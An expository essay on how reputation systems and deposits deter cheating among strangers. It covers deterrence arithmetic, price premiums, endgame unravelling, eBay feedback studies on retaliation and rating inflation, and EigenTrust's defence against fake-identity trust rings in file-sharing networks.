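# Reputation, Stakes and Honest Behaviour in Markets and Multi-Agent Systems

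## When honesty pays: dominant strategies, repeated dealings and deposits

Reputation systems and deposits are two old ways of keeping people honest when they trade with strangers. A reputation is a record of past conduct, attached to an identity, that others use to decide whether and how to deal with its holder. A deposit, also called a bond or a stake, is money or tokens that a participant locks up in advance and can lose for misconduct. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) traces reputation mechanisms from the medieval law merchant and the Champagne fairs through eBay to recent proposals for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for people or for one another.

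Two questions apply to all of these very different designs. The first is whether a visible record makes honesty the best policy whatever others do, or only if others do what the design expects of them. The second is whether a deposit changes the answer. Both can be answered with a little arithmetic.

### A single sale

Suppose a buyer pays 100 to a seller they have never met, for goods the buyer values at 120. The seller then either ships the goods or keeps the money without shipping. Shipping costs the seller 90, so an honest sale earns a profit of f = 10, while the gain from cheating is G = 100. The two will never meet again, nobody keeps a record, and no court will intervene.

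| | Buyer pays | Buyer walks away |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers if paid | seller 10, buyer 20 | seller 0, buyer 0 |
| Seller cheats if paid | seller 100, buyer −100 | seller 0, buyer 0 |

If the buyer pays, the seller earns 100 by cheating and 10 by being honest. If the buyer walks away, the seller earns the same either way. Cheating is therefore a dominant strategy, one that is best for a participant whatever the others do. The tie in the right-hand column makes it only "weakly" dominant. The buyer has no dominant strategy, since whether to pay depends on whether the seller is honest. But a buyer who can work out the seller's position expects to lose the money, and walks away. Cheating and walking away form an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is best given the others. It is the only equilibrium in the table, and it leaves both sides worse off than an honest sale would.

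Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, analyse nearly the same game, in which an internet provider chooses high or low quality and a customer chooses whether to sign up. Low quality is the provider's dominant strategy, so the customer doesn't sign up. They then add a clause that lets the customer quit if she finds the service poor, so a low-quality provider earns no more than it would without a contract. High quality is now better for the provider if the customer signs up, but low quality is better if she doesn't, so neither is dominant. The game has two equilibria, one with good service and a signed contract, the other with poor service and no contract. Both sides prefer the first, but neither can move the game there from the second by changing only its own choice.

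The threat of losing business through a bad reputation works in much the same way. It can make honesty worthwhile, depending on the customers.

### Repeated sales and the deterrence condition

Now let the seller make one such sale every period, indefinitely. Four more quantities matter:

- β, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next period's income is worth today.
- p, the detection probability, is the chance that somebody notices a cheat, attributes it to the right party and punishes it.
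- L, the reputation loss, is the difference in future earnings between keeping a good record and having a record as a known cheat, valued as of next period.
- S is the stake.

Write V for the value of entering next period with a good record. A seller who delivers today gets f + βV. A seller who cheats gets G today. With probability 1 − p nothing further happens, and the seller still enters next period with V. With probability p the seller loses S and enters next period with V − L. Subtract one from the other, and V drops out. Delivering is at least as good when

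**G − f ≤ p(S + βL)**

The left side is the extra money from cheating once, and the right side is the expected penalty. The economics of crime uses the same reasoning. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Our condition is a little cruder because it treats the seller as risk-neutral, so a 10% chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 100. Real offenders may not weigh the two equally. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the chance of conviction affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment does.

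Suppose β = 0.95 and p = 0.8. An honest seller earns 10 every period, which is worth 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200 in total. If buyers permanently refuse to deal with anyone caught cheating, then L = 200, and the expected penalty without a stake is 0.8 × 0.95 × 200 = 152. This exceeds the extra 100 − 10 = 90 a seller makes by cheating, so reputation alone is enough to deter it. Cheating repeatedly doesn't help either, because a seller who cheats at every sale until caught collects about 123 in total, compared with 200 for honesty.

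Suppose instead that buyers never look at records, while the seller, the goods and the detection rate stay the same. A seller caught cheating then sells as much next period as an honest one, so L = 0, the expected penalty is zero, and the seller gains 90 by cheating.

The next table gives the seller's total earnings, in today's money, if the seller delivers in every later period that buyers allow. The last row adds a stake of 120, which is assumed to earn interest while held, so it costs an honest seller nothing.

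| Seller's action today | Buyers shun known cheats | Buyers ignore records |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers | 200 | 200 |
| Cheats once, no stake | 138 | 290 |
| Cheats once, stake of 120 | 42 | 194 |

Without a stake, the seller's best strategy depends on what buyers do, so honesty is an equilibrium strategy but not a dominant one. The honest equilibrium is fairly stable once established. A seller whom everybody shuns has no future business to protect and would cheat any buyer who relented, so each buyer has good reason to keep shunning that seller. Distrust is just as stable. If buyers trust nobody, a clean record earns a seller nothing, so the seller would cheat anyone who did pay, and buyers are right to trust nobody.

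With the stake, delivering earns more than cheating in both columns. If L is zero, the condition requires 0.8 × S to be at least 90, so S must be at least 112.5. The two penalties add together, so a smaller stake is enough when reputation also deters cheating. If buyers punish a known cheat only weakly, so that the cheat loses just 100 in future earnings, reputation contributes 76 of the required 90, and a stake of 17.5 covers the remaining 14.

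A big enough stake makes honesty dominant only if the detection probability p and the forfeiture itself don't depend on what other participants do, and in many systems they do. If detection relies on buyers' complaints and buyers stop filing them, p might fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The expected loss on the stake of 120 is then 60, and cheating is profitable again. If other participants impose the penalty by voting, the seller's best choice also depends on how they vote.

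The other requirement is that buyers don't reward cheating. Some customers for inspection reports, for example, might prefer an inspector known for passing bad goods, which would make L negative. At L = −50, the stake of 120 and the effect on reputation together give 0.8 × (120 − 47.5) = 58, which is too little to deter cheating.

### From a good record to a good income

In a working market, L comes from a series of steps that Hu and colleagues draw as a loop. An agent does something observable. Counterparties and platforms judge the action against their norms, reward or punish the agent, and add the result to a record under the agent's identity. The record affects how credible the agent looks, credibility affects whether others will trust it with work, and the work produces new conduct to judge.

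The first part of this chain is monitoring, which is any process that observes or checks conduct and produces the evidence behind a rating or penalty. Monitoring determines p. A later part is gating, which makes access to tasks, buyers or privileges depend on a minimum reputation or stake. Hu and colleagues give the example of Uber, where a low rating may put off customers and a rating below the platform's threshold can get a driver removed. Gating and buyers' own choices together determine L.

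The penalty shrinks if any link in the chain breaks. Hu and colleagues note that nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and that much of the rise in ratings reflects laxer standards rather than better service. If a careless host and a careful one get about the same score, L is small however many people read the reviews. Hu and colleagues also cite a result from evolutionary biology that is similar in form to the condition above. Helping strangers in the hope of later help from others can last only if the probability of knowing a recipient's reputation exceeds the cost of helping divided by its benefit.

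The end of the chain, where reputation turns into income, has a less obvious requirement. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assume conditions about as favourable to reputation as they could be. Buyers share all their information at no cost. If a firm cheats one buyer, all of them know by the next period, never forget, and never again buy from that firm any product whose quality they can't check beforehand. The firm can't return to the industry under a new name, which rules out whitewashing (escaping a bad record by changing identity). In the terms used here, p = 1 and the shunning is total.

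Even so, at the ordinary competitive price every firm cheats. Competition pushes the price down to cost (including a normal return on the firm's resources), so honest sales bring no surplus and a firm loses nothing by forfeiting them. In the condition, f = 0, so L = 0. Perfect information about who cheated therefore does not deter cheating at this price. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality that they can verify before buying.

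Klein and Leffler argue that a firm stays honest when its price is high enough above cost that the stream of future surplus is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. They compare this premium to "protection money" that consumers pay for good behaviour. A higher price also raises the gain from cheating, but on a single sale it raises the honest seller's gain by the same amount, so G − f stays the same while L grows. The exception is a cheat who can suddenly sell far more than usual. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at an interest rate of 5%, some premium will work unless the cheating firm expands its output by more than about 20 times. A factory is unlikely to manage that, but someone selling a file that costs nothing to copy might.

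*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) gives a formula for the premium. A firm can always play "fly-by-night" by cutting quality to the minimum, selling once at the high price, and leaving. For honesty to be at least as profitable, the margin over cost must be at least the interest rate per period times the cost saved by cutting quality. In the running example the saving is 90, and a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5.3%, so the seller needs a margin of about 4.7 if buyers always detect cheating. If they detect it 80% of the time, the formula divides the interest rate by 0.8, and the required margin rises to 5.9. The deterrence condition gives the same figure. The seller's actual profit of 10 is well above this. At a profit of 5, the expected penalty would be 76, which is less than the saving of 90, so the seller would cheat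 even if buyers never forgot it.

Delay can make cheating profitable even when detection is certain. If detection takes three periods, the seller can keep cheating until then, and the margin needed to keep the seller honest under Shapiro's formula is about 15, more than this seller earns.

A permanent margin over cost attracts competitors, but they can't undercut existing firms because buyers would take a lower price as a sign that the firm means to cheat. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until it builds a reputation, and the later premium exactly repays that loss. The published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), describes the premium as both preventing quality cuts and compensating sellers for their investment in reputation.

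In Klein and Leffler's account, competing firms spend the money on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as an expensive sign bearing the firm's name or a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. They liken this spending to collateral. In one of their examples, which comes very close to a deposit, a franchising company may insist on owning or leasing the land under a franchisee's outlet. The franchisee pays for the fixtures and loses most of their value if the company ends the arrangement, so the franchisee may need no price premium to stay honest.

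### The last sale

All of this depends on there being a next period. Suppose everybody knows that the seller will retire after the tenth sale. At the tenth sale the seller has no future business to lose (L = 0) and will cheat, so buyers, who foresee this, won't buy. That makes the ninth sale the last one that could happen. A seller caught cheating there loses only a tenth sale that was never going to take place, so L = 0 again and buyers stay away. The same reasoning rules out every earlier sale, back to the first. Klein and Leffler note in a footnote that no premium is large enough to guarantee quality when the final period is known. Raising the price in the last period only increases the seller's gain from cheating.

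The unravelling comes from the buyers' foresight as much as from the seller's greed. Trade never starts because buyers anticipate that the seller will cheat near the end. If they instead trusted any clean record to the very end, the seller in the example would cheat only in the last two periods.

An uncertain ending is less destructive. Klein and Leffler argue that premiums may still work if buyers know that firms don't last for ever but can't predict when any one firm will exit, and that buyers then accept that some of their purchases will be from firms in their last period. But a chance of closing down makes future income worth less, exactly as a lower discount factor would. With the numbers above, reputation alone stops deterring cheating once the seller thinks its chance of having to close is more than about 3.3% per period. A seller in financial trouble, or one whose product is about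 to become obsolete, could easily be past that point without any buyer knowing.

A stake doesn't unravel in this way if the seller gets it back only after somebody has checked the last sale. Cheating at the tenth sale would gain the seller 90 but lose an expected 0.8 × 120 = 96, so the seller delivers regardless of what happens in period eleven. Buyers know this and buy, and the ninth sale goes through for the same reason.

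If the seller can withdraw the stake before the last sale, or after the sale but before a complaint could arrive, the stake does not deter cheating in the final period and the unravelling starts again. However, a stake refunded later without interest must be larger. The minimum of 112.5 assumes that the seller values the stake at its full amount on the day of the cheat. If the refund comes one period later without interest, each unit is worth only 0.95 to the seller on that day, and the minimum rises to 118.4.

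### Why deposits are not everywhere

If deposits work in the last period, with forgetful buyers and without any price premium, it is puzzling that they aren't more common. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) examines this puzzle for employers and staff. In its basic model, a worker posts a bond and then works or shirks. Shirking is worth 1 to the worker, and the firm catches it with some small probability even if it spends nothing on supervision. A bond of 1 divided by that probability is enough to deter shirking, by the same calculation that gave 90/0.8 = 112.5. The firm can then pay the going wage and spend nothing on monitoring. The logic holds even in absurd cases. With a 1% chance of detection, the seller in the running example would need a stake of 9,000.

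In practice, employers spent money on supervision and security and rarely required up-front bonds. Dickens and colleagues estimate that about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and they cite a survey that put business spending on security at about $12 billion a year.

One possible reason is mistaken punishment. Suppose a checker wrongly takes an honest seller's stake 1% of the time. With detection at 80%, the required stake is 113.9, and an honest seller loses about 1.1 per sale on average, which is tolerable on a profit of 10. With detection at 5%, the required stake is 2,250 and the seller loses an average of 22.5 per sale, so honest sellers leave the market. A large stake is therefore a poor substitute for good monitoring when the checker makes such errors. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this explains much of what employers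 do, because a firm could use checks that are rare but accurate.

Lack of cash is another candidate, and they find it insufficient too: most workers have some savings, yet firms don't ask even for those.

Dickens and colleagues take more seriously the problem that whoever holds the bond has a reason to declare a fault and keep the money. Sending forfeited bonds to a charity doesn't fully solve this, since an employer could still threaten a worker with forfeiture to get longer hours or lower pay. They doubt that this problem is what limits bonds at the typical firm, and think legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishments do to morale are better explanations. Neither explanation obviously applies to a market run by software, but the holder would still be tempted to seize the deposit, and somebody would still have to decide whether a fault really occurred. Taking away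 part or all of a stake after that decision is called slashing.

Locking money up also has a cost. If a stake of 120 earns no interest, a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 gives up 6 per period by leaving it there, more than half of the honest profit. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes the same trade-off in markets for AI agents, where a larger stake can weaken the incentive to cheat while making honest operation more expensive.

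They tie the stake to the amount of business the agent handles, because a fixed stake can be too small when the agent makes many sales at once. In the running example, a seller who takes orders from ten buyers at once and cheats all ten gains an extra 900, while the stake that covered one sale is still only 120.

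## eBay: what a seller's rating is worth and what it prevents

eBay, the online auction site, is one of the most studied markets in which strangers relied on ratings with almost no deposits behind them. By custom the buyer paid first and the seller shipped afterwards, so each sale had the structure of the single sale described above. Escrow services would hold a payment until the goods arrived, but few traders used them. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, add that eBay itself imposed no penalty for bad ratings, apart from pursuing fraud. The stake S was therefore close to zero, and honesty had to come from the detection probability p and the reputation loss L (or from ordinary decency, which the deterrence condition leaves out).

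After a sale, buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative and add a one-line comment. A user's score was the number of distinct users who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one, and eBay showed it on every listing. Bidders had to click through to another page to see how many negative ratings a seller had received. Ratings earned as a buyer counted the same as ratings earned as a seller. Anyone could register again under a new name, but had to start from zero.

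eBay changed these rules often. When it introduced feedback in February 1996, any user could rate any other, whether or not the two had ever traded. From February 2000, as Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, recount, every new rating had to relate to a particular transaction. eBay began displaying the percentage of positive ratings in 2003. Its changes of 2007 and 2008 went further, and dealt with sellers who punished buyers for complaining.

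### What buyers pay for a good record

Sellers with high scores get better prices in most studies, but the scores may not be the reason, because these sellers may also write better listings, answer questions faster or have better goods. Resnick and colleagues review fifteen earlier studies, nearly all of which have this problem. The results also conflict, with three studies finding no effect of positive ratings and one finding that negative ratings attract more bidders.

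Their own experiment removes most of these differences. John Swanson, a co-author of the paper, was an established eBay postcard dealer with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He made up 200 matched pairs of postcard lots and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his established identity and the other to one of seven new identities he also ran. The goods, service and starting prices were the same. To keep bidders from noticing the experiment, he made the listings look a little different and posted the two lots in each pair in different weeks.

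In the 198 usable pairs, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% under the new names. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on the $14.99 median lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 18%. Treating lots that sold at the minimum bid differently gives a premium of about 19%. Some of the premium may also come from old customers rather than from the public score. People who had already left feedback for Swanson accounted for 24% of the bidding on the established name's lots, compared with 11% on the new names' lots.

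A smaller experiment tested the effect of negative ratings on new sellers. The researchers used fictitious accounts to buy lots from three of the new identities and left each identity one or two negative ratings, with comments that the goods were not as described. They then compared 35 more matched pairs. The identities with negative ratings sold 40% of their lots and the clean ones 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratings had no apparent effect on prices either.

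Buyers who ignored those negatives missed useful information. In eBay transactions from one day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positives and a clean record received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of sales. For sellers with one earlier blemish, the figure was 2.50%. Resnick and colleagues think that most bidders never clicked through to the details and looked only at the net score, which was about the same for both groups. Cabral and Hortacsu's earlier finding that the percentage of negatives had no effect on prices until eBay began displaying it supports this explanation. If this is right, L depended on how eBay displayed ratings as much as on what the seller did.

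Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, follow sellers over time and find a much stronger reaction to negative feedback. When a seller received a first negative, weekly sales growth fell from 5% to -8%. Later negatives arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the postcard experiment. Sales growth depends on how much a seller lists as well as how much buyers want, so part of the drop may come from sellers losing interest. Later negatives may arrive faster because a seller with a blemished record has less to protect and takes less care, or because buyers become more willing to complain. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, find evidence for the second explanation in eBay's administrative data. After a well-rated seller gets a negative, other buyers become more likely to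 leave a rating, especially if their own experience was bad.

### Is the premium big enough?

The 8.1% premium comes from the experiment, but converting it into a value for L requires assumptions, so the other figures in the next table are illustrative.

Take a dealer who sells 20 lots of postcards a week at $15 each. Goods and postage cost the dealer $10 a lot, which is what a cheat saves by not delivering. If caught, the dealer has to start again under a new name and needs a year to win back the premium. A slow recovery is plausible, since the new identities in the experiment collected up to 17 positives without any measurable improvement in their prices. The dealer then loses about $24 a week, or $1,250 over the year. (Discounting makes little difference over so short a time.)

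Now suppose the same dealer offers an electric guitar for $1,620, and costs are again two-thirds of the price. That price is close to the average in one of the studies that Resnick and colleagues review. The last column is for a specialist who sells one such guitar a month and earns the same 8.1% premium.

| | Postcard dealer cheats on one $15 lot | Postcard dealer cheats on one $1,620 guitar | Guitar dealer cheats on one $1,620 guitar |
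|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gain from cheating, G − f | $10 | $1,080 | $1,080 |
| Premium lost over a year, L | $1,250 | $1,250 | $1,575 |
| Detection probability needed | 0.8% | 86% | 69% |

A premium of just over a dollar is plenty to protect the buyer of postcards, because the dealer collects it a thousand times a year. Resnick and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why eBay worked as well as it did. For the guitar, the premium is barely enough. At the 80% detection rate used earlier, the postcard dealer would cheat on the guitar and the guitar specialist would not, but the score on the listing didn't distinguish between them. A record built on cheap goods is weak security for an expensive one, because the temptation to cheat depends on the size of the cheat relative to the seller's normal business.

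The table also overstates how well reputation deters cheating, because it assumes that one cheat destroys the whole record. A dealer with 2,000 positives could probably get another negative or two without anybody noticing. Cabral and Hortacsu's growth rates give a rough alternative estimate of the loss. If a dealer starts at 20 sales a week, and sales shrink by 8% a week for four weeks instead of growing by 5%, the dealer loses about 25 sales, worth $126 at a profit of $5 each. That loss still deters cheating on a single lot of postcards if the chance of detection is above 8%, but it would not deter cheating on the guitar even if detection were certain.

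Resnick and colleagues do not claim that the market had reached the kind of equilibrium that theory describes. To know that, they would need the profit from cheating, the number of sales it takes to build a strong record, and the number of times a seller can cheat before losing it, none of which they measured.

### Why so few bad experiences reach the record

The calculation takes p as given, but on eBay p depended on buyers who had little to gain and something to lose by reporting a bad sale.

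eBay published each rating as soon as a user left it, so a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and answer in kind. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. About 70% of traders left feedback. If they had decided independently, both sides would have rated each other in 49% of transactions, but the actual figure was 64%. When the seller rated second, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.88, compared with 0.35 when the buyer rated second. In cases where both ratings were bad, the seller had gone second more than 85% of the time, typically within a day of the buyer's complaint.

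Getting a bad rating hurt buyers because many of them also sold on eBay, which gave each user a single score for both roles. In one of Bolton and colleagues' samples, around 65% of users had both bought and sold. Buyers adapted by complaining late, when the seller had less time to respond, or by not complaining at all.

In the spring of 2007 eBay added "detailed seller ratings", which let buyers give sellers one to five stars for things like the accuracy of the description and the speed of shipping. Sellers could not rate buyers this way. eBay published only averages, and only after ten ratings, so a seller couldn't tell who had given which rating. The old public ratings continued, so Bolton and colleagues could compare the two and see what buyers had been hiding. Among buyers who gave the lowest anonymous rating, about 15% gave the same seller a positive public one. They had good reason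 to, since sellers retaliated against 47% of the buyers in this group who complained publicly and 0.4% of those who hid their displeasure.

Retaliation was rare, at less than 1.2% of the transactions in which both sides left feedback, because the threat was usually enough to deter negative feedback. In the running example, suppose half of the cheated buyers who would otherwise report keep quiet, so p falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The expected penalty from reputation then drops from 152 to 76, which is less than the 90 gained by cheating. Cheating becomes profitable even though every buyer still shuns every known cheat, because too few cheats are reported.

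eBay went further in May 2008 and stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings for buyers at all. eBay's *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008) gives fear of retaliation as the reason. It also says that buyers who received negative ratings went on to trade less, which hurt other sellers.

Klein and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment, with monthly data on about 15,000 users between 2006 and 2009. The anonymous star ratings stayed the same, so the study could use them to compare sellers' behaviour before and after. Buyers' satisfaction rose significantly after May 2008, while sellers left the market at the same rate as before. Klein and colleagues conclude that careless sellers mostly improved rather than quit, probably because better service cost them little compared with leaving. This is about the best evidence there is that raising p changes conduct on a real market.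 However, eBay's notice, from its Indian site, lists several other changes for the same month, including a ban on withdrawing ratings by mutual consent and a seven-day wait before buyers could complain about established high-volume sellers. If these also applied on the American site then, they may explain some of the improvement.

A laboratory experiment by Bolton and colleagues supports this. In it, 192 students traded for 60 rounds. In each round, three bidders competed for one seller's good, and after being paid, the seller chose its quality, from zero to 100%. Some groups used eBay's old open ratings, some used blind ratings, where neither side saw the other's rating before giving its own, and some used the open ratings plus a one-sided rating by the buyer. Sellers with a score of 10 delivered high quality about half the time under open ratings and about 80% of the time under either alternative.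 Adding one-sided ratings raised the market's efficiency by 27%. Blind ratings raised it by 16%, but that increase may have been due to chance.

Quality and prices fell towards zero in the final rounds under all three systems, as the argument about the last sale predicts. But that argument also implies that trade should never have started, and the students trusted one another until near the end of the session. People evidently don't reason all the way back from a known last round, or don't expect others to.

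Protecting buyers from retaliation doesn't make them more likely to leave ratings. Leaving a rating is a favour to strangers, and when buyers and sellers rate each other, people do it partly to get a rating back. On Amazon's German site, where in effect only buyers rate, Bolton and colleagues' survey suggests that sellers received ratings on about 40% of sales, roughly half the share on eBay. RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, switched from open to blind ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating hardly changed, and programmers received fewer ratings.

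Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of eBay transactions. Sellers received negative ratings about 1% of the time. Taken at face value, these figures imply about one negative rating for every 20 dissatisfied buyers, but they come from different samples, and many mildly dissatisfied buyers wouldn't have thought a negative rating was fair. To account for buyers who leave no rating, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales rather than by the ratings received.

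### Inflated and purchased ratings

Nearly every seller looks excellent because most complaints are missing from the ratings. Nosko and Tadelis found that the median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings and a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2%.

Kindness makes this worse over time. On Uber and Lyft, people treat anything below five stars as a bad rating, so a passenger who had a passable ride gives five to avoid hurting the driver. As more passengers do this, a four looks worse, and the next passenger is more reluctant to give one. Careless and careful drivers end up with similar scores, like the Airbnb hosts in the previous section, and the main penalty left is removal from the platform for a very low rating.

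Sellers can also buy good ratings. eBay's rule that every rating must belong to a transaction makes fake ratings cost money but doesn't prevent them, and the fictitious buyers in the postcard experiment show how easily someone can meet the requirement. Since eBay added up ratings from buying and selling, a user could also earn a respectable score honestly but cheaply by buying many small items and paying promptly. Cabral and Hortacsu's *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2004) has a model in which better sellers gain most from building up a record this way, so a bought record doesn't always indicate a dishonest seller.

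One of the 2008 changes probably made scores easier to fake. Until then, a trading partner could add only one point to a user's score, however often the two traded. Afterwards, the same partner could add one point every week. eBay wanted to reward sellers with repeat customers, but the change also let two cooperating accounts give each other 52 points a year.

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. Buying reviews briefly raised a product's average rating and sales. After the sellers stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products, which suggests that many of the products were poor. Real buyers eventually corrected the ratings, but only after buying the product and being disappointed. Language models have since made review text almost free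 to produce, but where a site ties reviews to sales, faking a review still requires paying for a purchase.

### Why a perfect record can wear out

Even if all of these problems went away, and buyers reported honestly and read every rating, reputation would still have a weakness if ratings were noisy. For example, a buyer may blame the seller for a parcel lost in the post. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved a general result about this case in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*.

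In their setting, buyers don't know whether a seller is committed, and always delivers, or ordinary, and delivers only when it pays. An ordinary seller can profit by behaving like a committed one, so that buyers mistake it for one. By the theorem, this can't last forever if monitoring is noisy but informative enough for buyers to learn from a long record. In every equilibrium, they eventually become almost certain that an ordinary seller is ordinary. The result applies to any conduct, like delivering after payment, that an ordinary seller wouldn't choose in a one-off sale.

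Suppose, in the running example, that an honest sale draws a bad rating 5% of the time and a dishonest sale 80% of the time. If buyers expect ordinary sellers to cheat, they will think an ordinary seller is 16 times as likely to get a bad rating on a sale as a seller committed to honesty. After a bad rating, they should therefore divide by 16 the odds that the seller is committed.

- If buyers start out 50% sure that the seller is committed, one bad rating takes them to about 6%. They stop buying, so the seller has a strong reason not to cheat.
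- If they start out 99% sure, the odds go from 99 to 1 down to about 6 to 1, and buyers are still 86% sure. A buyer who pays 100 for goods worth 120 will take the risk as long as the chance of delivery is above 83%. They go on buying.

A seller whom buyers trust almost completely can cheat once and lose little of that trust, because buyers attribute the bad rating to bad luck. An ordinary seller in this position will sometimes cheat. But buyers can detect repeated cheating. Someone who cheats on every third sale gets bad ratings on 30% of sales, against 5% for a committed seller, and after a few dozen sales bad luck is no longer a believable explanation.

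An ordinary seller couldn't avoid this by never cheating. Buyers would become nearly certain that the next delivery will arrive, so a single bad rating would hardly affect them, and the penalty that made honesty worthwhile would disappear. The problem doesn't arise with perfect monitoring, because one cheat would prove that the seller is not the committed type.

This theorem concerns the very long run, and a seller may make a fortune and retire before it matters. It also doesn't imply that honesty must end. Once buyers know that a seller is ordinary, the two sides are back in the repeated game of the previous section, where good conduct can survive if buyers reward it, but general distrust can also persist. Dellarocas analyses eBay-style ratings in a market of opportunistic sellers and finds that they can support a high average level of cooperation that stays stable over time. Publishing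 a seller's detailed history, or summarising more ratings, doesn't improve on this.

The usual reply to the theorem is that buyers in real markets never become so certain. Cripps and colleagues themselves point out that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing buyers' doubts. Businesses change hands, good employees leave, and a seller who was reliable last year may be short of money this year. Suppose this keeps buyers from being more than 95% sure of a seller. One bad rating then lowers their confidence to 54%, well below the 83% they need to buy, so the seller has to be careful on every sale. In this example the penalty works as long as buyers' confidence before the bad rating is below about 98.8%. But honest sellers also lose customers whenever a parcel goes missing.

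Dropping old ratings has a similar effect. In 2008 eBay began to calculate the percentage of positive ratings from the last 12 months only, so older praise could no longer offset a seller's recent complaints. eBay said it did this because recent feedback is a better guide to a seller's current performance. It added that unfair negative ratings would do less lasting harm, though this is also true of fair ones.

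There is little evidence that long-established eBay sellers exploited their reputations in mid-career. In the 1999 data, sellers with at least 500 positives drew no complaints in 658 sales, whether or not they already had a blemish, though some unhappy buyers may not have complained. But Cabral and Hortacsu find that sellers with poorer records were more likely to leave, and that just before leaving they received more negatives than their lifetime average. This is what one would expect of sellers with no future sales to protect, but it also fits a failing business that can no longer fill its orders. Some of those who left may have come back under another name, in which case their penalty was to sell at a newcomer's prices for a while.

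## File-sharing networks: reputation when new identities are free

An eBay seller who came back under a new name lost their feedback score and had to accept a newcomer's prices. The file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, such as Gnutella, had no prices and no company in charge, and anyone could create a new identity for free. Each user's computer, or "peer", broadcast requests for files and downloaded them directly from other peers that offered them. Some peers answered almost any request with a decoy, a tampered or broken file.

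*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a way for peers to work out one another's reputations without a central record-keeper. It identifies bad peers rather than bad files because a malicious peer can produce any number of bad files.

### How EigenTrust computes a score

Each peer i counts its good downloads from peer j, subtracts the bad ones, and calls the result s_ij. It then turns these ratings into shares that add up to 1:

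**c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0)**

Without this step, a malicious peer could give its friends a rating of a million. The drawback is that a peer with a rating of −3 gets the same zero as a stranger.

Peer i has dealt with only a few others, so it asks the peers it trusts for their opinions and weights each opinion by its trust in the peer who gave it. It can then ask the peers they trust, and so on. If C is the matrix of all the shares and t is the list of scores, each round replaces t with Cᵀt. After enough rounds every peer arrives at the same list, the principal eigenvector of Cᵀ, which gives EigenTrust its name. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in much the same way. EigenTrust assumes that a peer who supplies good files is also honest about other peers.

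Take four peers. A, B and C share good files, and D shares mostly decoys but has sent C one good file.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's ratings | – | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B's ratings | 5 | – | 5 | −3 |
| C's ratings | 5 | 4 | – | 1 |
| D's ratings | 4 | 0 | 0 | – |

Peer A gives half of its trust to B and half to C. B gives half to A and half to C. C gives 50% to A, 40% to B and 10% to D, and D gives everything to A. Each peer starts with 25% of the trust and passes it on in these proportions. A receives half of B's, half of C's and all of D's, for a total of 50%. B then has 22.5%, C has 25% and D has 2.5%. After the next round, A, B, C and D have 26.25%, 35%, 36.25% and 2.5%, and after more rounds their scores settle at about 34%, 30%, 32% and 3%.

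Now D creates two fake peers, E and F. D gives all its trust to E, E gives all its trust to F, and F gives it all back to D. C still passes a tenth of its trust to D every round, but no trust leaves the ring. The honest peers lose about 3% of their remaining trust per round until the ring holds all of it, even though D has made only one good upload.

EigenTrust's defence is a small set of pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers. In each round a fraction a of all trust goes back to them, whatever the ratings are:

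**t(new) = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap**

Here p divides the returned trust among the pre-trusted peers. In the next table, A is the only pre-trusted peer and a = 0.2.

| Final share of trust | A | B | C | D and its fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ring, no pre-trusted peer | 34.4% | 30.1% | 32.3% | 3.2% |
| Ring, no pre-trusted peer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| No ring, A pre-trusted | 43.5% | 26.3% | 27.9% | 2.2% |
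| Ring, A pre-trusted | 39.9% | 24.2% | 25.6% | 10.3% |

The ring still raises D's own score from 2.2% to 4.2%. But the number of fakes no longer affects the ring's total, which would stay at 10.3% even if D added a thousand more, because all of it comes from C's rating. If the network instead shared out the returned 20% equally among all peers, each fake would bring D an unearned share. The ring, with three of the six identities, would then hold more than half of the trust.

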